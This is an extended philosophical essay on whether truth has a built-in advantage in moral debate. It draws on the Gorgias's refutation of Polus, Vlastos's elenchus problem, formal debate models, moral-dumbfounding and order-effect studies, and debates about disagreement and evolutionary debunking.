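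If disproving a claim means deriving its opposite from true premises, he is obviously right. But people with true beliefs often contradict themselves under questioning, because they also have false beliefs. An honest witness who correctly remembers a robbery may also believe that the street lamp was on, and a barrister who shows that the lamp was broken can make her whole story look doubtful. Cross-examination therefore favours the truth only if people who defend false positions usually do worse under it than people who defend true ones.

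### The refutation of Polus

Polus points out that nobody else agrees with Socrates. Socrates replies that he needs only one witness, Polus himself. He claims that Polus, like everyone else, already believes that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, and he sets out to prove this from premises that Polus accepts. Scholars call this method the elenchus, from a Greek word for refutation. Clifford Roberts, in *Callicles' Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato's Gorgias*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

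1. One thing is more shameful than another only if it is more painful or worse.
2. Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
3. So doing wrong is either more painful than suffering it or worse.
4. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it.
5. So doing wrong is worse than suffering it.

Socrates reaches the first premise by talking about beauty, since the Greek word for "shameful" also means "ugly". He and Polus agree that people call bodies, colours, sounds and laws beautiful because they are pleasant or useful, so ugly or shameful things must be painful or bad. Polus had already accepted the second premise, although he thinks that suffering wrong is worse. He accepts the fourth because victims plainly suffer more pain than the people who wrong them. An editor's note in *Gorgias (excerpt)* explains that "worse" here means more harmful to the person concerned. Polus already agrees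 that wrongdoing is morally bad, so Socrates has to show that it is bad for the wrongdoer.

Gregory Vlastos, a leading scholar of Socrates, argued in 1967 that Socrates' refutation of Polus fails because it never settles who feels the pain. Pakaluk (2005), in *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?*, explains that Socrates' examples concern people who see, hear or think about something. A beautiful body pleases the people who look at it, so a shameful act should pain the people who hear about it. But the fourth premise is about the pain of the people directly involved.

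| Who feels the pain | Do Socrates' examples support premise 1? | Is premise 4 true? |
|---|---|---|
| People who see or hear about the act | Yes | Doubtful |
| The wrongdoer and the victim | No | Yes |

If Socrates had asked whether doing wrong or suffering it is more painful to think about, Polus could have said that a successful villain upsets most people more than an innocent victim does, because they feel resentment more strongly than pity. Doing wrong would then be more shameful because it is more painful to observe, but that would not show that it is worse.

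"Worse" has the same ambiguity. Mackenzie warns in *A Pyrrhic Victory* (1982) that Plato tends to call things good or bad without saying for whom. Polus could say that Archelaus's murders are shameful because they are bad for the Macedonians. That would satisfy the first premise without showing that they are bad for Archelaus. This gap seems more serious than the one about pain, since harm to other people is the most natural explanation of why murder is shameful.

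Pakaluk defends Socrates against Vlastos in *But the Refutation Wasn't Refuted* (2005). He argues that we must have some reason for judging an act shameful, and that the pain we feel on judging it can't be that reason, because the judgment comes first. On his reading, the pain in the first premise must therefore belong to the act itself, which makes the argument valid. But this only moves the difficulty, because Polus must now accept that an act can repel us only by being painful or bad, and he can still ask for whom it is bad. *The Refutation of Polus in Plato's Gorgias Revisited* (2016) calls the argument "not fallacious but incomplete", because Socrates justifies one of its main premises only later in the dialogue.

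The argument also compares doing a wrong with suffering the *same* wrong. A commenter on Pakaluk's post pointed out that the argument gives no reason to think telling a lie is worse for a person than suffering a terrible injustice.

Later in the *Gorgias*, an ambitious politician called Callicles makes a different objection. He says that doing wrong is more shameful only by a convention the weak majority invented to restrain the strong. He thinks that by nature, suffering wrong is both worse and more shameful. Roberts explains that Callicles takes the first premise to be about what is shameful by nature and the second about what is shameful by convention, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Roberts doubts that Polus had this distinction in mind, but anyone defending Polus's view can now use it.

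James Doyle, another scholar who commented on Pakaluk's post, thinks the refutation achieves something even if it is invalid. Doyle argues that Polus's position is unstable because he envies tyrants but still wants to call their crimes shameful. Callicles drops the conventional view that the crimes are shameful. If Socrates is right about justice, this puts Callicles further from the truth than Polus but makes him harder to refute, just as extreme positions are easier to defend against a series of matched cases. Socrates eventually forces Callicles to retreat from another claim, that pleasure and goodness are the same thing. Callicles then says that he was joking and that of course some pleasures are better than others. But he never gives up his view that the best life is one of unrestrained appetite, and by the end he is sulking and refusing to take part.

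### The problem of the elenchus

Even a flawless refutation would show only that Polus's beliefs cannot all be true. He could keep his view that suffering wrong is worse than doing it and reject one of the premises instead. Yet Socrates claims to have proved his own view true. In 1983 Vlastos called this the problem of the elenchus. Socrates claims to have proved a thesis false when he has shown only that it conflicts with premises nobody has given any reason to accept.

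As with Singer's pond, the effect on a judge depends on what she was surest of beforehand. Suppose she gives each of the three premises a credence of 0.9 and Polus's thesis a credence of 0.5, and treats all four as independent. She then notices that they can't all be true. The chance that at least one premise was false was 0.27, so the chance that the thesis was true and a premise false was 0.5 × 0.27, or about 0.14, while the chance that the thesis was false was 0.5. Her credence in the thesis should therefore fall to 0.14 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.21. But if she had started at 0.95, as most of Polus's audience may have, the same calculation would leave her at 0.84. She should then suspect that one of the premises is wrong, even if she can't tell which.

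Vlastos suggested that Socrates relied on two assumptions:

- **A.** Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- **B.** Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.

If Socrates had a false moral belief, then by A he would also have true beliefs that contradict it, so his beliefs would be inconsistent, contrary to B. All his moral beliefs must therefore be true. So when Polus's thesis conflicts with premises that Socrates shares, the thesis must be false. A also implies that Polus cannot avoid refutation for long by rejecting a premise, because he will always have other true beliefs that Socrates can use against him.

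Assumption A would give truth an enormous built-in advantage, because a skilled questioner could in principle refute every false moral position from its defender's own beliefs. But there is little reason to believe A. According to *Socratic Philosophizing*, a survey of the scholarly debate, Vlastos thought that Socrates accepted A because it had always proved true in his experience. Richard Kraut objected that Socrates had a finite number of arguments, so he could not be confident of always finding another. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith objected, more basically, that the elenchus reveals only inconsistency, so even a perfect record of refutations would not show that the beliefs Socrates used were the true ones. A clever Callicles could have built a similar record by questioning respectable young men who praised justice but secretly envied tyrants.

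Brickhouse and Smith also found a gap in the reasoning from A and B. According to A, the beliefs that contradict a false moral belief are true, but they need not all be moral beliefs. Suppose a farmer believes that he may drain his slurry into the stream, that it is wrong to poison his neighbours' water, and that the stream feeds their well. His two moral beliefs are consistent with each other and conflict only when combined with his belief about the well. Socrates' moral beliefs could likewise be consistent with each other even if one of them was false.

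Vlastos soon conceded that only the *Gorgias* contains evidence that Socrates assumed A. Kraut gave a simpler account, in which every argument starts from premises that nobody has argued for, and Socrates just picks ones that seem compelling. This is probably the best defence of the elenchus, but it makes the elenchus much like any other argument. Like a consistency argument, it then favours the truth only if the beliefs that seem most credible are mostly true.

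### Giving up the wrong belief

Vlastos's article fascinated the American philosopher Donald Davidson because it raised the question of whether philosophy can discover truths or only make our existing beliefs consistent. In *Plato's Philosopher*, Davidson says that doing the latter "may as easily reduce as increase our store of knowledge". Suppose a person has three beliefs that conflict, and exactly one is false. If he gives one up at random, two times out of three he will discard a true belief and keep the false one.

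Davidson nevertheless thought that Plato returned late in life to something like the elenchus, Socrates' method of cross-examination, as a way of reaching truth through consistency. That method would be reasonable if people's beliefs were mostly true. Davidson argued elsewhere that they must be, because we can only understand what someone says by assuming that she is right about most things. If a man's remarks about rain made sense only on the assumption that he was wrong about clouds, water and the sky, we would conclude that we had misunderstood him. The argument is plausible for rain but doesn't help much in ethics, because a slaveholder can be right about thousands of ordinary matters, including how to treat his own children, and wrong about slavery. Even if most of his beliefs are true, they may not include the ones needed to refute him.

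Potter (1993), in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, raises a related objection to assumption A. Someone with a false belief might have only one true belief that contradicts it. He doesn't know which of the two is true, so he might reject the true one. His beliefs would then be consistent even though one was false, which A rules out. A is therefore true only if there are some true beliefs that people cannot get rid of.

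A father who beats his son for crying might believe that hurting a child is wrong unless it does the child some good and, when he is honest with himself, that the beatings do no good. If an opponent points out that he is acting wrongly by his own beliefs, he could stop, but he could also decide that the beatings toughen the boy up. He would then be consistent, but worse than before the conversation, because he would now beat his son with a clear conscience.

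Potter considers two ways to protect the beliefs that a refutation needs. One is to keep any belief that the other person shares, but people can agree on a falsehood, and everyone who comes to philosophy has already rejected some truths. The other relies on the idea that moral truths may depend on each other so closely that a person can't reject one without contradicting the rest. For example, what we think about justice and courage depends on what we think is good. Potter ultimately defends the second solution, but only for ethics, and adds that moral truths are especially hard to give up because it is in our interest to believe them.

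Neither part of this defence is convincing. Because moral beliefs depend on each other, errors spread among them as well as truths. A man who is wrong about what is good for people will probably be wrong about justice too, and his mistakes will support one another, as those of an ideally coherent Caligula would. As for our interests, Polus and Callicles deny that justice is good for the person who practises it, so Potter can't use that claim to explain why Socrates is bound to refute them.

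### Why the answerer has to be sincere

Socrates repeatedly tells people to answer with what they really believe. Davidson finds this surprising, because logicians can show that a set of claims is inconsistent whether or not anybody believes them. When the sophist Protagoras offers to accept a premise "if you wish", Socrates angrily refuses, saying that he wants to refute "you and me".

Vlastos's interpretation explains why Socrates insists on sincere answers. Assumption A is about people's real beliefs, so it can't help Socrates if Polus is free to say whatever suits him. Polus could deny that doing wrong is shameful as soon as he saw where the argument was going, and Socrates would never find out whether Polus's beliefs conflict. Brickhouse and Smith add that Socrates is examining how people live as well as what they say, so he learns nothing about someone's life from an answer they don't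 believe.

Honesty isn't enough, though. In *The Strangeness of Socrates*, Irwin says Socrates must also assume that people start with fairly reasonable moral beliefs, and that when his questions change their minds, their new views are more reasonable than their old ones. The father who beats his son answers honestly and has some reasonable beliefs, but fails the last condition.

Shame can also make an answer insincere. According to Callicles, Polus was too embarrassed to say what he really thought, so he said that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. If so, Socrates refuted a view that Polus didn't hold. Embarrassment often helps the better side, since few people want to defend murder in public. But in a slaveholding town, a man who thinks his slaves are his equals may be too embarrassed to say so, and a questioner could use his evasions to make him look confused. Public cross-examination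 therefore favors respectable views, whether or not they are true.

In formal debates the organisers often choose which side each speaker defends, so nobody expects the speakers to believe their answers. Questioning them is still useful because they have to commit to answers before they know which ones will hurt their case, which makes it harder to invent ad hoc premises.

### A model of debate

The German philosopher Gregor Betz developed a formal model of debate with a rule that nobody can refute the truth. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the model with two debaters. A position in the model assigns "true" or "false" to every proposition under discussion, and arguments rule out positions.

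Take three propositions about animals:

- *p*: it is wrong to hurt a dog for fun.
- *q*: it is wrong to hurt a pig for fun.
- *r*: it is wrong to eat pork.

Each of *p*, *q* and *r* can be true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, possible positions. The argument "*p*, therefore *q*" removes the two positions in which *p* is true and *q* is false, one with *r* true and one with *r* false. In the simulations, every argument has two premises and removes only one of the eight positions. For example, "*p* and *q*, therefore *r*" removes the position of someone who condemns both kinds of cruelty but sees nothing wrong with eating pork.

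When an argument rules out a debater's position, she moves to the nearest remaining one, the one that requires changing her mind about the fewest propositions. If several are equally near, she picks one at random. A woman who condemns hurting pigs or dogs for fun but eats pork has three equally near options: she can decide that eating pork is wrong, that hurting pigs for fun is fine, or that hurting dogs for fun is fine. Real people would rarely choose at random here, but the model captures the problem of the elenchus quite well.

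Suppose for illustration that all three propositions are true. The woman starts with two true beliefs. One of the possible moves gives her three, but the other two leave her with only one, so on average she ends up with fewer true beliefs than before. This table shows what a first refutation does, on average, to people at different distances from the truth:

| True beliefs before the refutation | Average number afterwards |
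|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.67 |

A single refutation therefore helps people who are mostly wrong and tends to set back people who are nearly right. Everyone can still reach the truth if the debate is long enough. In the basic version of the model, no argument can remove the true position, so only that position is left once the debaters have removed the seven false ones. Individual debaters may move away from the truth for a while before then.

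The true position survives in this model almost entirely because of the rule that protects it. If there is nothing wrong with eating pork, then "*p* and *q*, therefore *r*" would eliminate the true position, so no one in the model is allowed to use it. Real debaters could follow this rule only if they already knew whether eating pork was wrong.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose that each argument attacks one of the remaining positions at random, that attacks on false positions always succeed, and that the debate continues until one position is left. The result then depends on how often an attack on the true position succeeds:

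| Chance that an attack on the truth succeeds | Chance that the truth is the last position left |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 20% | 61% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 100% | 12.5% |

In the bottom row, the participants accept arguments against the true position as readily as arguments against false ones, and the debate does no better than picking one of the eight positions at random. In the second row, they recognise nine out of ten bad arguments but still eliminate the true position more than a fifth of the time, because a single mistake removes it permanently.

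Handfield and colleagues found something similar when they let their simulated debaters accept some arguments that wrongly rule out the truth. Once a debater has ruled out the truth, further arguments can lead them further away from it. When nobody made such mistakes, pairs did best if both debaters looked for arguments against their own positions. When debaters did make mistakes, less argumentative pairs did better in long debates, since they often reached a stalemate before either debater had ruled out the truth.

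The researchers also assumed that people dislike changing their minds. Each debater's payoff was *w* × *v* − *d*, where *v* is the number of true beliefs she ends with, *d* is the number of times she changes her mind about a proposition, and *w* is how much she cares about the truth. Debaters who cared little about the truth preferred not to debate, so each was right about half the propositions on average. When error rates were substantial, even debaters who cared considerably more usually refused to debate.

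The propositions in the model are logically independent, so a false position is no more likely than a true one to contradict itself. The model therefore can't show that moral truth has a structural advantage. It does show that debaters able to recognise bad arguments could find the truth even if their starting positions were completely wrong.

### People who cannot explain their views

A true position gains little from cross-examination if the people who hold it can't defend it. In 2000 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy reported a study in which an interviewer challenged 30 students' moral judgments about several stories. They never formally published it, but it became one of the best-known studies in moral psychology. In the most famous story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once while travelling abroad. They use two kinds of contraception,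 enjoy it, keep it secret, decide not to do it again and feel closer afterwards.

Most people say at once that this is wrong. When they mention birth defects, the interviewer reminds them that Julie and Mark used contraception, and when they mention emotional damage, that neither was hurt. Many students abandoned one reason after another without changing their verdict, and said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Students did this less when they discussed whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Haidt called the reaction moral dumbfounding, and took it as evidence that people usually judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

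Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this interpretation in 2015. In three studies they found that participants tended not to believe that what Julie and Mark did was harmless. The interviewer could manoeuvre even participants whose reasons had not been rebutted into looking dumbfounded, and they later took back what they had said. Once the researchers left out everyone who thought the act might cause harm, or who thought that breaking such a norm is wrong in itself, their estimate of how many people were dumbfounded fell to about zero.

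Cillian McHugh and colleagues tried in 2017 to measure dumbfounding more carefully. They interviewed 31 people about four stories. Participants admitted having no reason in 17% of cases and gave only a bare assertion, such as "it's just wrong", in another 9%. When the researchers moved the task to a computer and included a bare assertion in a list of answers, a large share of participants chose it. When the list instead offered an admission that they had no reason, only 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample chose it. Including people who wrote bare assertions in their own words raised these figures to 32% and 24%. People are evidently much more willing to say that something is just wrong than to admit that they can't say why.

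In 2020 McHugh and colleagues replied to Royzman's team that people may agree with a reason a researcher suggests without having based their judgment on it. It would be better evidence if they mentioned the reason unprompted and applied it to other cases. For example, someone who condemns Julie and Mark because they might have been hurt should also have some doubts about boxing. Few participants met this standard for reasons about harm, and when McHugh's team excluded only those who did, they again found some dumbfounding.

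This is a sensible test of whether a reason explains someone's judgment, but it is too demanding as a test of whether she *has* one. Most English speakers know that "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" sounds wrong, but very few can state the rule. They are responding to a real pattern, which a linguist could describe. Moral judgments may sometimes work the same way. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong, because he couldn't have known he would get home safely. Julie and Mark may have taken a similar risk with their relationship. A student might sense this but be unable to explain it to an interviewer who keeps repeating that nobody was hurt.

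An interviewer can test this by offering her the reason and then changing the case so that the reason no longer applies. If she stops objecting once she is convinced that there was no risk, she was probably responding to the risk. If her verdict stays the same whatever the interviewer changes, she may have no reason beyond the verdict. The verdict could still be true, since any chain of reasons has to end somewhere, but she would have nothing else to offer a judge who doesn't share it.

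False views can leave people just as lost for words. Someone who grew up thinking that marriage between people of different races is disgusting may run out of reasons and insist that it is just wrong. A speaker's silence is therefore only weak evidence against her position, and a judge should usually give more weight to an answer that contradicts an earlier one. Preparation should help, because a debater who has a week to think can find reasons that a student misses in a short interview. It helps less when nobody has worked out the reasons yet. A villager in 1400 who was horrified by the burning of a heretic would have had very little to say to a trained theologian, who could draw on centuries of arguments for the practice.

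## The objection that moral arguments end in contested intuitions

Anyone who keeps asking for reasons will eventually reach a claim with no further reason behind it. Sampson, in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory*, calls such claims basic premises, because their only support is that they seem plausible. In ethics they are usually *moral intuitions*, judgments that seem true on reflection without being inferred from other judgments. Many philosophers think that this reliance on intuitions defeats the idea that true moral positions have a built-in advantage in argument.

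If two engineers disagree about whether a bridge can carry a forty-tonne lorry, somebody can load the bridge and measure how far it bends, and a judge can read the gauge without sharing either engineer's hunches. But two people can agree about everything that happens on a pig farm and still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat pork, because one finds it obvious that a pig's pain matters about as much as similar pain in a person and the other finds it obvious that it doesn't. No measurement can settle this, so the judge will side with whoever shares her starting point, and any apparent advantage for the true position only reflects her prior sympathy.

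A defender of the truth advantage needs judges to be right more often than wrong about the premises that decide debates, but doesn't need their intuitions to be certain. In the toy model of consistency arguments, the advantage disappeared only when judgments were no better than chance. So critics have to argue that moral intuitions are no better than chance, or at least that we have no reason to think they are any better.

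### Sorting the premises of an argument about pork

Not everything in a moral argument is an intuition. Here is a simple case against buying pork:

1. Pigs on factory farms suffer a great deal.
2. Most people who buy pork could eat well without it.
3. When people buy less pork, farmers raise fewer pigs.
4. It is wrong to help cause great suffering to an animal for a minor benefit.
5. Enjoying pork more than other food is a minor benefit.
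6. So most people who buy factory-farmed pork do something wrong.

| Part of the argument | Kind | What a judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Factual | Injuries, stress hormones, how hard pigs try to escape |
| Premise 2 | Factual | Studies of diet and health |
| Premise 3 | Factual | Sales and farm records |
| Premises 4 and 5 | Basic moral | Only whether they fit her other moral judgments |
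| The step to 6 | Logical | Whether the conclusion follows |

Anyone can check the argument's logic, whatever they think about pigs. The argument isn't quite valid as it stands, because it also needs the premise that these buyers gain only enjoyment, and an opponent could mention price or convenience.

Some factual premises are hard to check too. A vet can observe a pig's injuries but not its pain. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 89% of the philosophers who answered a question about other minds accepted that cats are conscious, compared with 65% for fish and 35% for flies. Respondents were much more divided about food, with 48% thinking it permissible to eat both animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances, 27% accepting only the products and 18% accepting neither. Since nearly all of them think that at least some animals have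 experiences, doubts about animal minds probably explain only a small part of this split.

Facts can still settle a debate between people whose moral premises differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's pork gives somebody 10 units of pleasure and causes pigs 500 units of suffering. A judge who gives a pig's suffering a tenth of the weight of a person's would put the harm at 50 and condemn the purchase. Only judges who give it less than a fiftieth would approve. If the pigs suffered only 20 units, any judge who gives it less than half would approve. So when the harm and the benefit differ greatly in size, judges with very different intuitions reach the same verdict, and a debater who establishes those facts can win over most of them, though not a judge who thinks animal suffering doesn't count at all.

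In other disputes, the facts do little to help a judge decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes a medical researcher who knows that a patient needs care and that providing it would slow down research that could help future patients. She still has to decide which of these facts matters more.

Suppose judges side with the truth 80% of the time when a dispute depends on facts. The table gives a rough estimate of the resulting truth advantage, in percentage points, for different mixtures of disputes.

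| Share of disputes that turn on facts | Judges right about 60% of basic moral premises | Right about 50% | Right about 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 52 | 48 | 44 |
| 50% | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 20% | 28 | 12 | −4 |

If half of all moral disputes were really about facts, true positions would have a considerable advantage even if judges could only guess about basic moral premises. This assumes, however, that everyone in the factual disputes shares *true* moral premises. If a whole town believes that only clever animals matter, learning that chickens are less clever than people thought will make the town treat them worse.

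Nobody knows how many moral disputes are mostly factual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that people often disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. It also describes disagreements that seem to have other sources. In 1954 the philosopher Richard Brandt published a study of the Hopi people of Arizona and concluded that factual beliefs could not explain why some of their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett traced certain kinds of violence among white people in the American South to a culture of honour, which permits harsh responses to small insults. John Doris and his colleagues tentatively argue that Northerners and Southerners might still disagree about such violence if both had all the facts. Perhaps neither group had thought very hard about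 its view. *Moral Disagreement* concludes that it is too early for confident estimates of how much disagreement would survive ideal conditions.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

When a debate comes down to intuitions, it matters whether the judge would have had the same ones on another day. Psychologists have found that ordinary people's verdicts on moral dilemmas depend on irrelevant details, such as which dilemma they read first. Some philosophers replied that trained philosophers would do better, an argument now known as the expertise defence. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* points out that this defence was fairly easy to test.

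Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order of cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It even seemed to affect the principles they endorsed. Of the philosophers who first considered diverting a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five, 62% later endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect, compared with 46% of those who first considered pushing a man into its path.

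The two researchers then looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the side-track case, called Switch, and either Push or Drop. In Push, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. The table shows how many participants from both groups gave the two cases the same rating.

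| Cases | Same rating when Switch came first | Same rating when Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

The order of the cases affected philosophers at least as much as the other participants. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated their two cases the same when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question, but the order affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who said they knew such cases well or already had a stable opinion about them.

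The wording mattered even more. In another kind of dilemma, participants chose between saving some of the people in a disaster for certain and gambling on saving them all. Among philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, but only 32% did when the same options were described by how many would be saved. The earlier effect on principles did not reappear, though. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed Double Effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing it second.

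In a debate, the speaker who chooses the first example or the wording can therefore gain votes for reasons unrelated to truth. Organisers can cancel some of this effect by repeating the debate with the order reversed. Order effects may not remove the truth advantage, because an unstable judgment can still be right more often than wrong. Most people rated Push worse than Switch whichever came first, so the order didn't change whether the majority was right about that comparison. Drop is more worrying, because the majority's answer depended on the order.

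Some verdicts also moved much more than others. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral, the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from mild approval to mild disapproval. The average for Push only moved from 5.5 to 5.2, which is still clearly bad. This suggests that order mostly affects intuitions that people hold weakly. It is less of a problem for a debater who relies on firm intuitions, but many debates are about cases like Switch.

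### What philosophers disagree about

Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take their survey, and 1,785 completed it. Of those who answered the question about moral theories, 37% favoured virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32% deontology (which starts from duties and rights), and 31% consequentialism (which judges acts by their results). Participants could choose more than one. If only one of these theories is correct, at least 63% of the philosophers who answered don't accept it, although they have probably heard the arguments for it many times.

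They agreed more about particular moral questions, and less than one might expect about some questions outside ethics:

| Question | Most popular answer | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first three months | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% |
| Turning the trolley to save five | Turn it, 63% | Don't, 13% |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to save five | Don't push, 56% | Push, 22% |
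| Does the external world exist, and can we know about it? | Yes, 80% | It depends on minds, 7% |
| Can a contradiction be true? | Impossible, 71% | Some are true, 12% |
| Which logic is correct? | Classical, 54% | Non-classical, 26% |

These figures support the objection in one respect. If argument steadily pushed people towards true moral theories, professional philosophers should have moved closer together. Yet among philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions on all subjects shifted by less than two percentage points. Some individuals may have changed their minds in opposite directions, cancelling each other out.

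But the survey is a poor guide to how often moral intuitions are right, because it covered questions that philosophers find interesting, and those are seldom questions that everybody answers the same way. We also can't learn much from the 82% agreement about abortion. It could come from good arguments, or from the fact that most of the participants work in universities in a few rich countries.

### Does disagreement show that judges are unreliable?

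J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral disagreement is evidence against objective moral values. People in some societies think monogamy is right and people in others don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* explains that Mackie thought such judgments "reflect adherence to and participation in different ways of life". He thought this explained the disagreement better than the idea that some societies had discovered an objective fact about marriage that others had missed. Scientists also disagree, but he attributed their disagreements to inadequate evidence. If he is right, people's approval of monogamy is evidence only of how they live.

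Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, separates several arguments that people tend to run together. One notes that the ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we reject it, and concludes that there is no objective truth about slavery. But the Greeks may have been wrong, so it follows only that there is no truth about slavery that everyone has always accepted. Mackie's version is better, since it concerns the best explanation of disagreement, but realists have explanations of their own. Self-interest affects moral beliefs more than it affects beliefs about chemistry, and people are often prejudiced or misinformed. Derek Parfit added that secular moral reasoning is still young. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation, criticises another realist explanation, that people who disagree about a practice share the same values. Enoch concludes that disagreement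 in itself has almost no weight against realism.

That seems right, but it gives very little support to the truth advantage, because the realists' explanations of disagreement are mostly lists of ways people go wrong. The explanations are still useful, because organisers can address some of the causes they list. For example, organisers can keep pig farmers from judging a debate about pork and give everyone else the facts about farms beforehand.

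Sarah McGrath's version of the argument is about what people can know. If someone disagrees with you about abortion, and you have no more reason to suspect that person of a mistake than yourself, McGrath thinks your belief isn't knowledge. It would be hard to show that you are the better judge. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but McGrath says we have no independent check on moral judges that isn't itself controversial. She also says that philosophers have studied these questions for a long time without coming to agree.

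Debates could favour the truth even if no judge could tell whether she was right on a given occasion. If every judge were right 60% of the time, for example, true positions would usually win. The lack of a way to check moral judgments is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to confirm the 60% figure.

In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) replies that we can have good reasons to suspect other people's judgment without first identifying any moral experts. Abolitionists could point out that many defenders of slavery made money from it, and McGrath later accepted that this was a good reason to distrust them. Sherman thinks a person can claim an advantage over her opponents if most people who have considered the matter agree that it is one, if her opponents would probably have to admit this on reflection, and if she can explain why they hadn't noticed that they lacked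 it. He applies this test to same-sex marriage and equality for women, whose opponents he thinks are more likely to be dogmatic, to favour whatever is traditional, or to be unaware of common errors in reasoning. He doesn't count having heard moving sermons in favour of same-sex marriage as one of his advantages.

Sherman needs most people without these faults to agree with him, even if most of his supporters have them, and he admits that he has no hard evidence of such agreement. Still, his approach provides a way to choose better judges without first deciding who is right, which a defense of the truth advantage badly needs. If a position gains votes as judges become better informed, less dogmatic and less personally involved, that is some evidence for it. The evidence is weaker if all the judges grew up with the same prejudice, because these improvements might not remove it.

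In *The moral evil demons*, Wedgwood (2010) replies that what it is rational for someone to believe depends on her own mental states, so she may reasonably trust her own intuitions in a way that she doesn't trust other people's. Even if this is right, her opponent and the judge may trust their own intuitions in the same way. Everyone may then keep their original view, which gives the true position no advantage in a debate between them.

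### Where the intuitions came from

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains evolutionary debunking arguments with an example based on one by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Natural selection shaped our values, favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. Sharon Street argues that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped them, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those truths.

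If this argument is right, almost everyone's moral intuitions come from the same suspect source, so adding more judges to a debate wouldn't help. But the argument leaves us with no idea how accurate those intuitions are. They could be right much more or much less than half the time, so it doesn't show that they are usually false.

Enoch (2010) accepts that realists have to explain why moral beliefs should match moral truths, and offers an evolutionary explanation. Roughly, natural selection led people to value survival and the things that promote it. If survival is generally good, then evolution pushed our values toward the truth, even though it didn't favour them for being true. This explanation relies on the moral premise that survival is good, so it won't persuade someone who doubts all moral premises. It also covers only cases where what is good also helped our ancestors to reproduce.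 Caring for children and keeping promises to neighbours probably qualify, while treating distant strangers or animals well may not. Even if Enoch is right, we should expect judges to be more reliable about some subjects than about others.

Dale and Saad consider global debunking arguments, which target all our moral values at once, the least plausible kind. When an argument would force us to give up so much of what we believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument. Local debunking arguments target only particular intuitions. François Jaquet attacks values that stem from our tendency to favour our own species. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence, since it is hard to see how concern for strangers would have helped anyone's genes.

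A successful local debunking argument would help whichever side doesn't depend on the discredited intuition. In the debate about pork, Jaquet's argument would make premise 4 easier to defend. But the other side can use debunking too. A pork eater might say that we feel sorry for piglets only because evolution made us care for human babies, and piglets look a bit like them. Debunking gives truth an advantage only if it discredits false intuitions more often than true ones. A judge has the best chance of getting that result if she asks of each side's intuition whether people would have it even if it were false.

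### The comparison with mathematics and logic

Mathematicians and people who rely on evidence also start from claims they cannot prove. One of Sampson's examples is the claim that a vivid memory of eating toast is a reason to believe that you ate toast. It is hard to argue for this without relying on memory at some point. Even the engineers' load test depends on trusting their eyes and assuming that a bridge that holds today will behave similarly tomorrow. If a claim were worthless without further argument behind it, all arguments would be worthless, including the ones against moral intuitions.

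The survey shows that philosophers also disagree about these other foundations. About one in eight of those who answered thought that some contradictions are true, but hardly anyone concludes that logic is a matter of taste. The principle that persistent disagreement discredits a belief is itself persistently disputed, so anyone who relies on it has to explain why it doesn't discredit itself.

A commenter on Leiter Reports (2015), a philosophy blog, argued that the comparison with mathematics still fails because mathematicians agree about an enormous number of propositions and disagree about very few, whereas the reverse is true of moral philosophers. One of the few disputed propositions in mathematics is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Mathematicians have proved that it can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms.

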